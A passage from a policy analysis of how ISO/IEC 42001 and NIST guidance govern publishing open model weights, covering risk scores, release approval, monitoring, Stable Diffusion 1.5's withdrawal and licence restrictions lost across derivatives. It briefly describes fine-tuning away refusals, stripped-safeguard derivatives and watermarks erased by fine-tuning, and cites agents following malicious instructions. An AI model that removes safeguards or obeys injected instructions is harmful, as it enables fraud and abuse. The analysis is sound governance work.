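| Published, without filters | 3 | 4 | 12 | Over |
| Published, fine-tuned to remove refusals | 4 | 4 | 16 | Over |
| Published, also fine-tuned on attack code | 4 | 5 | 20 | Over |

The weights are identical in the first two rows, but the score rises by half in the second because the filters and account checks are gone. In the third row, one skilled person can do the fine-tuning and share the result with many unskilled people. In the last row, the team raises the severity because it finds that the model can now also help destroy a victim's backups. The hosted model's score of 8 already left almost no room for an increase, since one more point of severity would have raised it to 10 and one more point of likelihood would have raised it to 12.

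These ratings are judgements, and people who want to publish the model can dispute them. The sales team, for example, might say that criminals can already get similar help from other open models. If the company counted only marginal risk, meaning the risk that release would add, it might rate the likelihood at 1 and arrive at a score of 4. That is a legitimate method, but the company counted all the harm when it gave the hosted model an 8. The two scores therefore aren't comparable, and an auditor could object under clause 6.1.2. The company could meet the objection by using the new method for every model and rescoring the hosted one.

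If the score of 20 stands, the company has four options, all of which can conform to the standard. It can drop the release. It can try to lower the risk, perhaps by retraining the model on different data or giving the weights only to vetted customers, and then score it again. It can raise its limit to 20. Or it can keep the limit at 9 and ask the designated manager to accept the risk as an exception. Clause 6.1.3 doesn't restrict which residual risks managers may accept, and the guidance on AI policies recommends having a process for "deviations and exceptions to policy". Some auditors might still see a contradiction in accepting a risk that the company's own criteria call unacceptable.

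An auditor who later examined the release could ask for a good deal of paper:

| Record | Source of the requirement | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Written scope | 4.3 | Whether the system covers publication of weights |
| Risk assessment process | 6.1.2 | The scale, the method and how the company applies its limit |
| Results of all risk assessments | 8.2 | The original 8, and the 20 if the team rescored |
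| Results of all impact assessments | 8.4 | Whether the team considered fine-tuned versions |
| Statement of applicability | 6.1.3 | Whether the company adopted the testing and deployment controls |
| Risk treatment process and results | 6.1.3, 8.3 | What the company did about the 20 |
| Test criteria and deployment plan | A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5, if adopted | What the model had to meet before the upload |

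This list doesn't include the manager's approval as a separate item. Clause 6.1.3 requires the company to obtain the approval and to keep information about its treatment process, but it doesn't explicitly require a signed decision. In practice, the company could hardly prove the approval without one.

If the company had published the model without rescoring the risk, the auditor could record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement) under clauses 8.2 and 8.4. A missing approval would be a nonconformity under 6.1.3. But if the file contains a risk score of 20, a properly approved exception and a completed deployment plan, the auditor has little to object to, whatever their opinion of the release.

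The auditor could object to the release if it broke one of the company's own rules. If the deployment plan barred the release of any model with a score above 9, without exception, then publishing one that scored 20 would breach A.6.2.5. A company with a firm rule is therefore worse off at audit than a company with a vague one. The objection would also probably come too late, because audits are yearly and a release doesn't have to wait for one. By the time the auditor reads the file, other people may have copied the weights, though the company can still fix its procedure for the next model.

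### What IBM's certificate covers

IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models, whose weights it publishes. The announcement by Gauthier and Leist doesn't mention who approves a Granite release, what result would stop one, or whether IBM has ever held a model back.

Gauthier and Leist list stress tests among the things IBM does "beyond certification requirements". If they are right, IBM could have earned the certificate without attacking its own models before publishing them. The text of the standard supports this reading, since a developer that adopts A.6.2.4 still chooses its own test methods.

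This is weak evidence about what happens inside IBM, because companies don't normally describe their approval procedures in product announcements. IBM may well have a strict procedure. But a customer can't infer from the certificate that anyone at IBM weighed the danger of publishing a particular model and decided to go ahead.

### Where other documents put the decision

A management system standard can require someone to authorise a release, as the quality standard ISO 9001 does. Under clause 8.6 of its 2015 edition, an organisation may not release a product to customers until it has satisfactorily completed the checks it planned, unless a relevant authority and, where applicable, the customer approve otherwise. The organisation must keep evidence that the product met its acceptance criteria, and its records must identify who authorised the release. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers operational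 planning, risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, but has no equivalent requirement.

The quality clause would not be enough for open weights. It allows an override, and acceptance criteria usually concern whether a product works as promised, with little attention to what a criminal could do with it. Still, the clause requires a named person to approve the product's release. A developer certified to both standards could treat published weights as a product and include its danger limit among the acceptance criteria. Annex D of ISO/IEC 42001 recommends using the two standards together, though it doesn't suggest this use.

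The more specialised ISO documents on AI can help a developer prepare the decision, but they don't require it. ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for guidance on risk management and to ISO/IEC 5338 for the processes of an AI system's life cycle. ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to impact assessment, came out in 2025, so the 2023 text of ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't mention it. The only outside document that ISO/IEC 42001 makes part of its requirements is ISO/IEC 22989, which covers concepts and terminology. An auditor checking conformity to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore can't fault a developer merely for ignoring the other three.

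Item Manage 1.1 of the NIST AI RMF explicitly calls for a determination of whether a system achieves its purposes and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". NIST's table of correspondences with ISO/IEC 42001 matches this item to five passages of Annex B guidance. Three concern the responsible or intended use of AI systems, one concerns development processes and one concerns verification and validation. The match is loose in places. The passage on processes for responsible use lists "required approvals", but it is about an organisation deciding whether to use a system, not whether to release one.

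NIST matched Manage 1.1, on deciding whether to proceed, only to the part of the ISO text that organisations are free to replace, and to none of the mandatory clauses. It matched the next two items, on ranking and responding to risks, to clause 6.1.3 among others. Leaving the deployment guidance out of the match for Manage 1.1 may have been a mistake, because the table lists the verification guidance twice in a row and the deployment guidance comes immediately after it in the standard. Including it would still not match Manage 1.1 to a mandatory clause.

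Another item in the framework, Measure 2.6, is stricter than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Under it, a developer should demonstrate before deployment that a system is safe and that its residual risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The invented model with a score of 20 and a limit of 9 would fail this test no matter who had signed the exception. Govern 2.3 also makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment, so the product manager couldn't be solely responsible for the decision. However, the organisation sets its own tolerance, and because the framework is voluntary, a developer that fails an item faces no formal consequence under it.

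NIST's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1, explicitly addresses published weights. It concerns large general-purpose models that people could misuse to threaten public safety, for instance by developing weapons or attacking computer systems. Under the draft, the developer should describe each threat before training, specifying who might misuse the model, which tasks they would have to complete, how the model would help with each task and what harm would follow. The developer should also plan how it will decide about deployment.

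Before a deployment, the developer estimates the risk that remains after safeguards, given how many people would have access and how much. If it can't manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to modify or delay the deployment. It also records why it judged the risk within its tolerance. That record would answer the question the ISO clauses leave open, because it gives a reason for going ahead with a particular deployment.

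For evidence, the draft recommends that evaluators try to get the model's best performance on dangerous tasks, fine-tuning it if necessary. Teams that attack the safeguards should consider every level of access, from an API to the weights, and consider testing the model with its safeguards removed. The risk team in the invented example did much the same. Because attackers may learn new methods after a release, the draft also suggests a margin of safety, which should be larger where the harm is more severe or less certain. It advises developers to consider offering a model through an API before publishing its weights.

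AI 800-1 is still a draft, and it may stay one. NIST issued this second version, which it describes as voluntary, after more than 70 experts commented on the first, and accepted comments on it until March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology rules, lists the status after that date as "processing consultation". In a March 2026 overview of its AI work, NIST (2026) listed the later documents AI 800-2, 800-3 and 800-4 but not 800-1.

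Version 1.1 of the University of California, Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adapts the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 23894 for companies that build such models. It advises holding weights back until a trial period has passed without substantial harm. A developer could add this condition to its deployment plan as one of the "appropriate requirements" under A.6.2.5 without waiting for NIST. It would have to set the length of the period and define substantial harm in writing before the period began.

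Under clause 6.1.3, a developer could also write its own control forbidding publication until its staff have tested a fine-tuned copy, the score is within the limit and someone outside the product team has signed off. Its internal audits would then have to check whether it followed the rule, because clause 9.2 covers an organisation's own requirements as well as the standard's. But the developer could repeal the rule before its next release, because clause 6.3 requires only that it make changes to its management system "in a planned manner".

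## What monitoring, change and decommissioning clauses can require after release

ISO/IEC 42001 still applies to a certified developer after it publishes a model's weights. The developer must control changes, measure results and correct failures, and it can still do most of this because the requirements concern its own processes. It can no longer log how people use the model or retire it, but the standard barely covers retirement.

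Suppose a developer learns in March that a language model it released in January gives wrong medicine doses for small children. The developer's options depend on whether it hosts the model or has published the weights.

### Changes, measurements and corrections

Clause 8.1 requires an organisation to control planned changes and to review the consequences of unintended ones, "taking action to mitigate any adverse effects, as necessary". A company that hosts the model can test a corrected version for new faults on a small share of requests before switching everyone over, and can switch back if the correction makes something else worse. A company that has published the weights can prepare a corrected version just as carefully, but it can't decide who installs it. People who have built derivatives would also have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version.

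The requirement to review unintended changes is harder to interpret. ISO's management system standards share much of their wording, and in that context the requirement more naturally refers to changes in an organisation's own operations. Soon after a release, someone else may publish a copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests. In ordinary language, that is an unintended change with adverse effects, so the developer would have to review it, but an auditor would struggle to insist on this wider reading.

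The part of clause 8.1 that matters more after release requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective, and to consider corrective action if they don't achieve the intended results. A developer that lists refusal training as a control therefore has to check whether the training still works. It can do this without access to users' machines, by testing popular modified copies or trying new fine-tuning attacks on its own copy.

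Under clause 9.1, the organisation decides what to monitor, how and when, and keeps evidence of the results. The clause does not list anything that every organisation must measure. A host might check the accuracy of its answers to real questions about doses, while a publisher might choose download counts, error reports and scores on its own tests. Both can conform, but their methods must give valid results. An auditor could therefore object if the publisher used download counts as evidence that nobody was misusing the model.

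When a nonconformity occurs, Clause 10.2 requires the organisation to correct the failure and deal with its consequences as applicable, then consider whether to remove the cause, and check that any action worked. The dosing fault would count as a nonconformity if the developer had required accurate medical answers. It would probably count even without such a requirement, because the standard's definition of a requirement includes expectations that are "generally implied". If a criminal uses the model to write fraudulent emails, the developer has not necessarily failed to meet any requirement, so the crime alone does not trigger the clause.

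The host could block questions about children's doses the same day, search its logs for people who had asked them, and warn those people. The publisher could issue a warning and a corrected version, but it has no list of the clinics that run the old one. Both companies could add children's doses to the tests for their next model.

### Operation and event logs

The more specific duties are in two optional Annex A controls. A.6.2.6 requires an organisation to define and document what a system needs for its ongoing operation. At a minimum, this "should include" monitoring, repairs, updates and support. A publisher can provide repairs and updates as new downloads, and offer support through a forum or by email.

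Monitoring is difficult for a publisher of open weights. The guidance in Annex B describes checking that a system works as expected on production data (the data it handles in real use), which the publisher doesn't see unless users send it. The guidance also recommends considering whether unexpected uses are appropriate, which the publisher can do only for uses it hears about. The publisher could still adopt the control and honestly document how little it can monitor, because the control requires it to define and document these elements but sets no minimum level of monitoring.

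Control A.6.2.8, on event logs, is harder to meet. The organisation must determine when to enable the logs, "but at the minimum when the AI system is in use". An organisation that hosts a model can record the time of each request, the data that went in and any output outside the intended range. Published weights may be in use on thousands of machines whose owners send the developer no records. Read literally, the control would cover all those machines. The guidance narrows it to systems that the organisation "deploys", which would leave out copies that other people run.

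A publisher could include logging software with the weights, and a hospital might use it to keep its own records. But users could delete the software as easily as they can leave off a filter. If the software sent records back to the developer, users would also lose the privacy of running the model locally.

### Where decommissioning appears

In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the word "decommissioning" appears three times across the clauses and Annexes A to C. Control A.4.6 requires an organisation to document the staff and skills it uses for tasks including decommissioning, and Annex B repeats that control. Annex C, which is purely informative, lists "issues with decommissioning" among possible sources of risk.

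None of the mandatory clauses specifically requires an organisation to plan a system's retirement or to be able to withdraw it. Some of the guidance comes close, since a plan for managing failures can include a way to restore an earlier version or turn off features, and the information for users can include the system's expected lifetime. However, the organisation may replace this guidance and define its own life cycle stages, which don't have to include retirement.

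The standard has no decommissioning clause, so it doesn't forbid a developer from publishing weights that can't be recalled. The developer could satisfy A.4.6 by recording who would take down the download page, so a certificate doesn't show that it has dealt with the irreversibility of the release.

The NIST AI RMF is more explicit, with three items on retirement or monitoring after deployment. NIST has matched each to passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001.

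| NIST item | What an organisation should have | Passages that NIST matched | What remains for published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.7 | Procedures for phasing out systems safely | B.6.2.6 | The developer can close its own service and download page |
| Manage 2.4 | Ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results don't fit their intended use | B.6.1.3, B.6.2.7, B.8.2, B.9.4 | It can publish a successor but can't deactivate copies |
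| Manage 4.1 | Active monitoring plans that cover user feedback, override, decommissioning, incident response, recovery and change management | 9.2.1, B.6.2.6, B.8.3, B.10.4 | It can collect feedback and respond to incidents, but can't override or decommission copies |

Only one of the matched passages, 9.2.1, is a mandatory clause, and it concerns internal audits. For Govern 1.7, NIST chose the guidance on operation and monitoring, which covers repairs and updates but not phasing out a system. NIST did not choose B.4.6, which uses the word "decommissioning". The match is therefore weak evidence that an ISO certificate covers what Govern 1.7 describes.

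Because of the "or" in Manage 2.4, a publisher could argue that it doesn't need to deactivate a faulty version if it releases a better one to supersede it. That works for the dosing fault, since clinics want correct doses, but not for a copy that someone has fine-tuned to help with fraud, because its users don't want the safer version.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that makes images from text. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), Runway created the model and Stability AI paid for the computing power to train it. Its withdrawal shows how much a developer can achieve by retiring a model whose weights are already public.

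In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study that searched the LAION-5B dataset for child sexual abuse material. LAION-5B is a public dataset of more than 5 billion pairs of images and text, parts of which were used to train the Stable Diffusion models. The study matched images against the digital signatures of known abuse images, and also used classifiers and searches for similar pictures. It found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside checks confirmed about a third of them, according to 404 Media (2024).

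Thiel told Fortune (2023) that legitimate platforms could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that lacked safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images. Yet version 1.5 was still on Hugging Face the following August and was the most popular image generator there, with over 6 million downloads in a month.

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face at the end of August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that it had not actively maintained. IEEE Spectrum's journalists had been asking why platforms still hosted the model, and they thought their questions had prompted the removal. Hugging Face said it hadn't taken the model down. Stability AI said it had never released or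 maintained version 1.5.

The model remained available elsewhere. Civitai, another image-model sharing site, still offered version 1.5 and hundreds of derivatives when IEEE Spectrum checked. A Civitai spokesperson said the company had no knowledge of the model's training data and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down* on Hugging Face, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai told people who relied on Runway's page to use something else. Casper and colleagues later included the Stable Diffusion 1.x family among models that research from 2025 had identified as common tools for deepfakes. That family includes more than version 1.5, but its use clearly outlasted Runway's page.

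The dataset was easier to repair. LAION, the organisation behind it, worked with child-safety groups to remove the abusive material and published a cleaned version. This did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original version. Thiel praised the clean-up but said that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images.

Runway's removal closed a very popular source of the model, which probably made it somewhat harder to find. None of these reports measures how far its use fell. Runway could also have published a warning about the training data and asked other sites to remove their copies. The statement ABC News quotes presents the removal as routine maintenance, which gave a site like Civitai little reason to do the same.

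### What the developer can still do, and what it can only infer

After a release, the developer still has full control over some tasks, has to rely on indirect evidence for others, and can no longer do a few.

| What is left | Tasks after weights are public |
|---|---|
| Fully possible | Publish a corrected version or a safety warning, remove the developer's own download page, receive reports, improve the process for the next model |
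| Possible only through indirect evidence | Learn how people use and modify the model, estimate the harm, find out whether users have adopted a correction |
| Impossible without the user's cooperation | Log the use of private copies, force an update, cut off a user, recall the weights |

The tasks in the first row can still reduce harm. Besides stopping downloads, a developer can offer a safer replacement that makes the harmful version obsolete sooner, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* suggests. This is most likely to work when the replacement is better at the jobs ordinary users care about.

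For the second row, Tse and colleagues suggest that a developer can gather indirect evidence by examining published derivatives, sharing warnings and incident reports with other organisations, and studying abuse of similar hosted models. They accept that this does not restore the developer's ability to see how people use its model, but it can reveal kinds of misuse that the developer hadn't considered.

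Each source misses a great deal. A criminal who fine-tunes a model for private use has no reason to upload it. Someone who receives a fraudulent email may not know that a model wrote it, let alone which one. Abuse of a hosted model may also differ from abuse of downloaded copies, because people who want to avoid the hosted model's filters and account checks can switch to a copy.

Watermarks and fingerprints could help to trace a model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise. One method uses software outside the weights to add the pattern as the model generates text, so a user can switch it off. Other methods build the pattern into the weights. A developer can also plant a fingerprint, such as an unusual response to a secret prompt, to recognise derivatives of its model.

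Signals in the weights are harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks can become undetectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning, merging two models, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. People make all of these changes for harmless reasons, so a watermark may disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

Investigators can also compare the weights of two models to infer whether one descends from the other, even if nobody planted a signal. Testing one pair takes little compute, but Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and thousands more models may arrive each day. The methods also work poorly on models with several parents and models trained to imitate another model's outputs.

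The UK AI Security Institute compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. They can be useful even though a determined person can evade them, and the institute thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, and for several image and video models, and found no mention of methods for tracing the model. Some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

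Even a perfect fingerprint would have limited value for the management system. It could show that a harmful model on a public site came from the developer's weights, and the developer could then ask the site to remove it, but it would not reveal how many private copies exist.

### How well developers monitor any deployed model

Monitoring of hosted models can look better than it is when compared with monitoring of open-weight models. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Participants described missing standards, high costs and the difficulty of monitoring a system without invading its users' privacy. They also had trouble combining logs from systems that run across many machines. A host can observe how people use its model, but it may not do this well.

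Rao and colleagues note that the downstream effects of open-weight models are difficult to track, which hinders monitoring. They quote a participant who called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract", but offer no method for solving the problem. This may be partly because the document covers only an AI system and the components it directly interacts with, not the wider spread of models through society.

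Some developers could probably monitor more with the access they have. Participants said many organisations don't check whether people break their terms of service, even though someone can fine-tune a model to produce child sexual abuse material. Nobody can inspect every private copy, but a developer can search public sites for derivatives that openly advertise a banned use. Participants also said incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, so a developer that waits for reports may miss harms that journalists don't notice.

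These remarks are anonymous and come from notes, so they can't show how common each problem is. Rao and colleagues set out to catalogue the difficulties and leave open who should monitor a system and who should fix any problems found. A publisher could use their six categories, which include security, compliance and large-scale impacts, to decide what to measure under clause 9.1, but it would still have to invent most of the methods.

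### The argument that only the developer's own work counts

A defender of the standard could say that these limits are not a defect, because ISO/IEC 42001 governs what an organisation does, and people who download a model are not part of it. Clause 4.1 requires the organisation to determine its role, clause 4.3 ties the requirements to its activities, and the logging guidance covers only the systems it deploys. A developer can therefore conform fully even though it has no control over downloaded copies.

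This is mostly right as a reading of the text. No clause requires an organisation to keep control of every system. An auditor who found that a developer couldn't recall its weights would have no requirement to cite, unless the developer had promised in its own rules that it could recall them.

Clause 8.3 requires the developer to verify that its risk treatment plan is effective, and to review and update the plan when a treatment fails. Suppose the plan relied on refusal training to prevent fraud, and a popular copy without refusals appeared a week after release. The developer couldn't remove that copy from people's machines, but it would have to reconsider the treatment and update the plan. That might mean warning banks, asking sites to remove the copy or changing how it trains the next model.

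The standard's definition of "performance" includes the results people achieve by using AI systems as well as the results of the management system. This gives an auditor some basis, though a limited one, for asking what happened after the model's release. Clause 9.1 explicitly requires the organisation to evaluate only the management system's performance and lets it decide what else to measure.

Clause 8.3 also affects what the developer can write in the plan before release. A plan for a hosted model may depend on reading logs and closing abusers' accounts. The developer can't verify that those measures work on copies it doesn't run, so it can't honestly rely on them in a plan for published weights. It has to find other measures, persuade the people who host and deploy the copies to take over the original measures, or ask its managers to accept a higher risk.

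## Whether third-party clauses reach people who adapt, host and deploy the weights

A developer that can no longer filter or log the use of its model can ask the people who run the copies to do so. Eight Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant here, covering information for users, reports of harm, intended use, and the division of responsibilities among an organisation, its suppliers and its customers. Two companies with a contract can follow these controls fairly easily. After a weight release, though, the developer doesn't know most of the people who have the model, and a company that builds a product on the weights may never have contacted the developer.

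### What the controls require of a publisher

Control A.10.2 is the broadest. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires an organisation to ensure that responsibilities in its AI system's life cycle "are allocated between the organization, its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties". The guidance in Annex B adds that the organisation should document every party that intervenes in the life cycle and each party's role. A company that sells a hosted model to a bank can allocate responsibilities in the contract. It might promise to test each new version, and the bank might agree to have staff check the answers. A publisher of weights can name the site that hosts its files and perhaps a few large users, but it can describe everyone else only by type, as people who fine-tune the model or build products on it.

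A stranger who downloads a model is plausibly one of the "third parties", so a publisher can't dismiss the control as irrelevant. But the control doesn't require the other party to accept its share of the responsibility, or even to know about it. A publisher could write in an internal document that anyone who fine-tunes the model is responsible for testing the result, then tell an auditor that it has allocated the responsibility. The auditor might find this inadequate but would struggle to identify which words of the control it breached.

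The other controls also mostly assume that an organisation knows whom it is dealing with.

| Control | What the organisation must do | What a publisher can do for people it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A.8.2 | Give users the information they need | Publish documentation with the weights and keep it up to date |
| A.8.3 | Let interested parties report adverse impacts | Run a public reporting address |
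| A.8.4 | Plan how to tell users about incidents | Post notices and ask hosting sites to repeat them |
| A.8.5 | Work out what it is obliged to report to interested parties | The same as any other developer |
| A.9.4 | Ensure that the system is used as intended | State the intended uses and follow them itself |
| A.10.4 | Consider its customers' expectations and needs | Ask the users it knows and guess for the rest |

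A.8.3 works best after a weight release because the person reporting doesn't need a relationship with the organisation. The standard counts anyone affected by an organisation's activity as an interested party, so a woman who finds her face in a fake sexual image can report it without an account or a licence, though she would still have to find out which model made the image.

A.8.2 is harder to carry out in full. The guidance says an organisation should validate that users have access to the information and that it is complete and current. A publisher can check its own page, but other people repost models under new names and with their own documentation. Someone using a derivative of a derivative may read an incident notice about the original model and not realise it concerns them.

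A.9.4 requires an organisation to "ensure" that a system is used as intended. The annex lists it under the objective that "the organization uses AI systems responsibly", so it is better read as a rule about the organisation's own use. On that reading, a publisher doesn't breach the control when a stranger uses its model for fraud. If the control were read without that objective, it would be impossible for any publisher to meet.

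The guidance on A.10.4 gives an example of sharing risk with customers, in which an organisation that sees a danger in how they will use its product gives them suitable information so they can treat the risk themselves. This works for a clinic that wants to avoid wrong doses, but not for a fraudster who intends to cause harm.

### What a licence, a use policy or a model card can allocate

A publisher can attach conditions to the download through a licence, which sets out what people may do with the files. The licence can also bind them to a use policy, a list of forbidden uses such as surveillance or malware. Many publishers also provide a model card, a page that describes the model, its tests and its limits, but the card isn't binding unless the licence makes it so.

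Many popular models come with no binding limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined 500 top models and found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, including 223 models under Apache 2.0. The paper argues that Apache 2.0 legally rules out added restrictions on use, because it grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions for redistribution. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and lists forbidden uses in the model card, that list is probably not binding.

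Apache 2.0 does allocate responsibility in another sense, because it provides the work "as is", without a warranty, and leaves the person who downloads it to decide whether it is fit for use. A publisher could cite this disclaimer under A.10.2, even though that person may be a student without the means to test a large model.

Other developers do restrict use. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid a list of harmful uses and require anyone who publishes a derivative to pass the restrictions on. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats it as a conflict when a model under a RAIL licence has a derivative under a different kind of licence. Meta's Llama licences and Google's earlier Gemma licences have their own restrictions. Google's terms for the first three generations of Gemma reserved a right to restrict use remotely,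 according to the blog post *The License Has a Chinese Co-Author*, but Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Google may not have lost much by dropping that right, since a company can hardly exercise it over a file on someone else's computer.

A licence is also hard to apply when a model's abilities pass to another model without the weights, as in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In *Output derivatives clause*, a message to the Open Source Initiative's licence-review mailing list, Duan (2025) withdrew a draft licence meant to cover such models, partly because nobody can reliably verify that distillation has taken place. Four months later, in the same thread, Duan (2026) proposed a revised version that requires distilled models to carry a notice of their origin. The notice would help honest developers credit their sources, but distillation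 would still be hard to verify.

### Building on weights from a supplier with no contract

A certified company that downloads someone else's weights also has duties. Under A.10.3, it needs a process to ensure that its use of suppliers' products fits its own approach to responsible AI, and the guidance lists models among what suppliers provide. The company could try to exclude that control, but mandatory clause 8.1 would still require it to control "externally provided processes, products or services" that are relevant to its management system. Neither provision mentions payment or a contract, so both cover weights downloaded for free.

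Some of the guidance depends on the company having influence over its supplier. Under it, the company should require the supplier to correct any component that doesn't perform as intended and ensure that the supplier delivers adequate documentation. A company that has only downloaded the weights can ask for both, but the developer isn't obliged to provide either.

Several American companies are in this position. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) reported on the use of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen use the report to argue for keeping such models out of federal contract work, but much of its account of the three companies comes from the companies' own documents and briefings.

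Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

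Suppose a company in Airbnb's position held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It could first confirm that it had the right files by downloading them from the developer's own page and checking them against any digital signature the developer had published. That would rule out a tampered copy, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves.

The company could then trace the licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) advises adopters to look up the training datasets that a model's developer declares, compare their licences with the model's, and treat any conflict or missing information as a risk. But the metadata on Hugging Face lists training datasets for only 7.1% of models. A company that followed the advice would flag almost every model it considered, so it would also need a rule for deciding which gaps to accept.

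The developer's safety tests may not help much either. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 for four kinds of evaluation suited to open weights. One family had all four, and most had none.

Outside tests can fill some of the gap. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American counterparts to follow malicious instructions. That is a good reason to test any agent before giving it access to customers' accounts. But a company can't use this result to predict how its own customised version of Qwen would behave, because Qwen is a different model and fine-tuning can change how a model responds.

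The company would therefore have to do much of the testing itself. It has less influence over the supplier than a paying customer of a hosted service would, but more control over the model. It can keep one version for as long as it likes, so the model doesn't change without warning. If it finds a fault, it can fine-tune the model without waiting for the developer. It also decides what data the model can reach. According to IANS, the committees accept that a company is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China if it runs the model on American servers.

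It should also know where it uses each model and how quickly it could switch. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. One model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace, while DoorDash could drop most of the others almost at once. Such a list would help an auditor check clause 8.1. But cost is a poor guide to risk, because a model that costs $500 to run and decides which customers get refunds could do more damage than an expensive one that edits menu descriptions.

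A contract doesn't always show what a company is buying. Anysphere sold its Composer 2 model under its own name, and the public didn't learn that Moonshot had made the base model until an independent developer identified it. Anysphere's customers could have had a sound contract and still not known about Moonshot. The ISO guidance might not have helped them, because its list of information that an organisation can give to users doesn't include the origin of an underlying model. If Anysphere had been certified, the guidance on A.10.2 would have encouraged it to document Moonshot's role, but only in its own records.

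The committees propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product that would let buyers trace each model's origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that this is one of 12 recommendations, which also include a standard for recording a model's origin. A buyer could ask for such a list now, as part of its process under A.10.3, but the seller could include only what it knew about the models it had built on.

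### How far restrictions travel

Composer 2 is one case in which a base model's origin went unmentioned. *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often restrictions get lost in the same way. In October 2025, the researchers collected information on all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one it was derived from. They selected 1,916 original models whose licences restricted harmful uses and traced 133,812 descendants up to ten steps away. Each step was a modification, such as fine-tuning, merging models or compressing one to save memory.

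The researchers used a program to search each descendant's licence for restrictions on harmful use, and tested it on 200 licences labelled by a person and a language model. Of the licences the program flagged, 96% did contain restrictions, and it flagged 91% of all the licences that contained them. That is accurate enough to make the overall pattern believable.

The share of descendants that still showed the restrictions in their public information fell by half about every 1.31 steps. At that rate, a share starting at 100% would fall to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues explain that a derivative inherits its parent's abilities through the weights, but keeps the restrictions only if its publisher restates them.

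They also asked whether an outsider could tell from public information which restrictions applied to a model. Outsiders could do so for 38% of models one step from the source. The figure rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26% at the sixth and 9% at the seventh. They call seven steps the "governance horizon" because the figure there is below the 20% cutoff they had set. The name makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since outsiders already couldn't identify the restrictions on 62% of models one step away.

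These figures describe what people disclose, and a restriction may still be legally binding even if people stop mentioning it. A missing restriction also doesn't mean that anyone has misused the model. Many people who leave the licence field empty probably haven't got round to filling it in. The study covers one platform at one moment, so it can't show whether disclosure is getting better or worse.

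For comparison, Xu and colleagues looked at Python software packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived works to keep its terms. On a scale where the GPL scores 1, the average restrictiveness of dependent packages' licences fell to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. They take this as evidence that the deeper losses among models come from how people derive them, since software keeps explicit references to the packages it uses. The comparison is suggestive, but software licences also lost almost half their restrictiveness in the first step, and a duty to share code is different from a ban on harmful uses.

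Restrictions are lost even more often when models are built into products. *Don't Trust the Label* also traced licences from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub. Licences that prohibit uses such as surveillance carried over to the application in only 4.2% of cases. The company that builds a product is often best placed to prevent a forbidden use, but its application's licence rarely repeats the ban.

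Derivatives whose makers have deliberately removed safeguards are harder to count. Casper and colleagues put the number of such text models in the thousands. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone, so models stripped on purpose are probably a small minority of all derivatives. Even so, one popular upload can supply everyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse. Neither count includes private copies.

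### What hosting platforms could change

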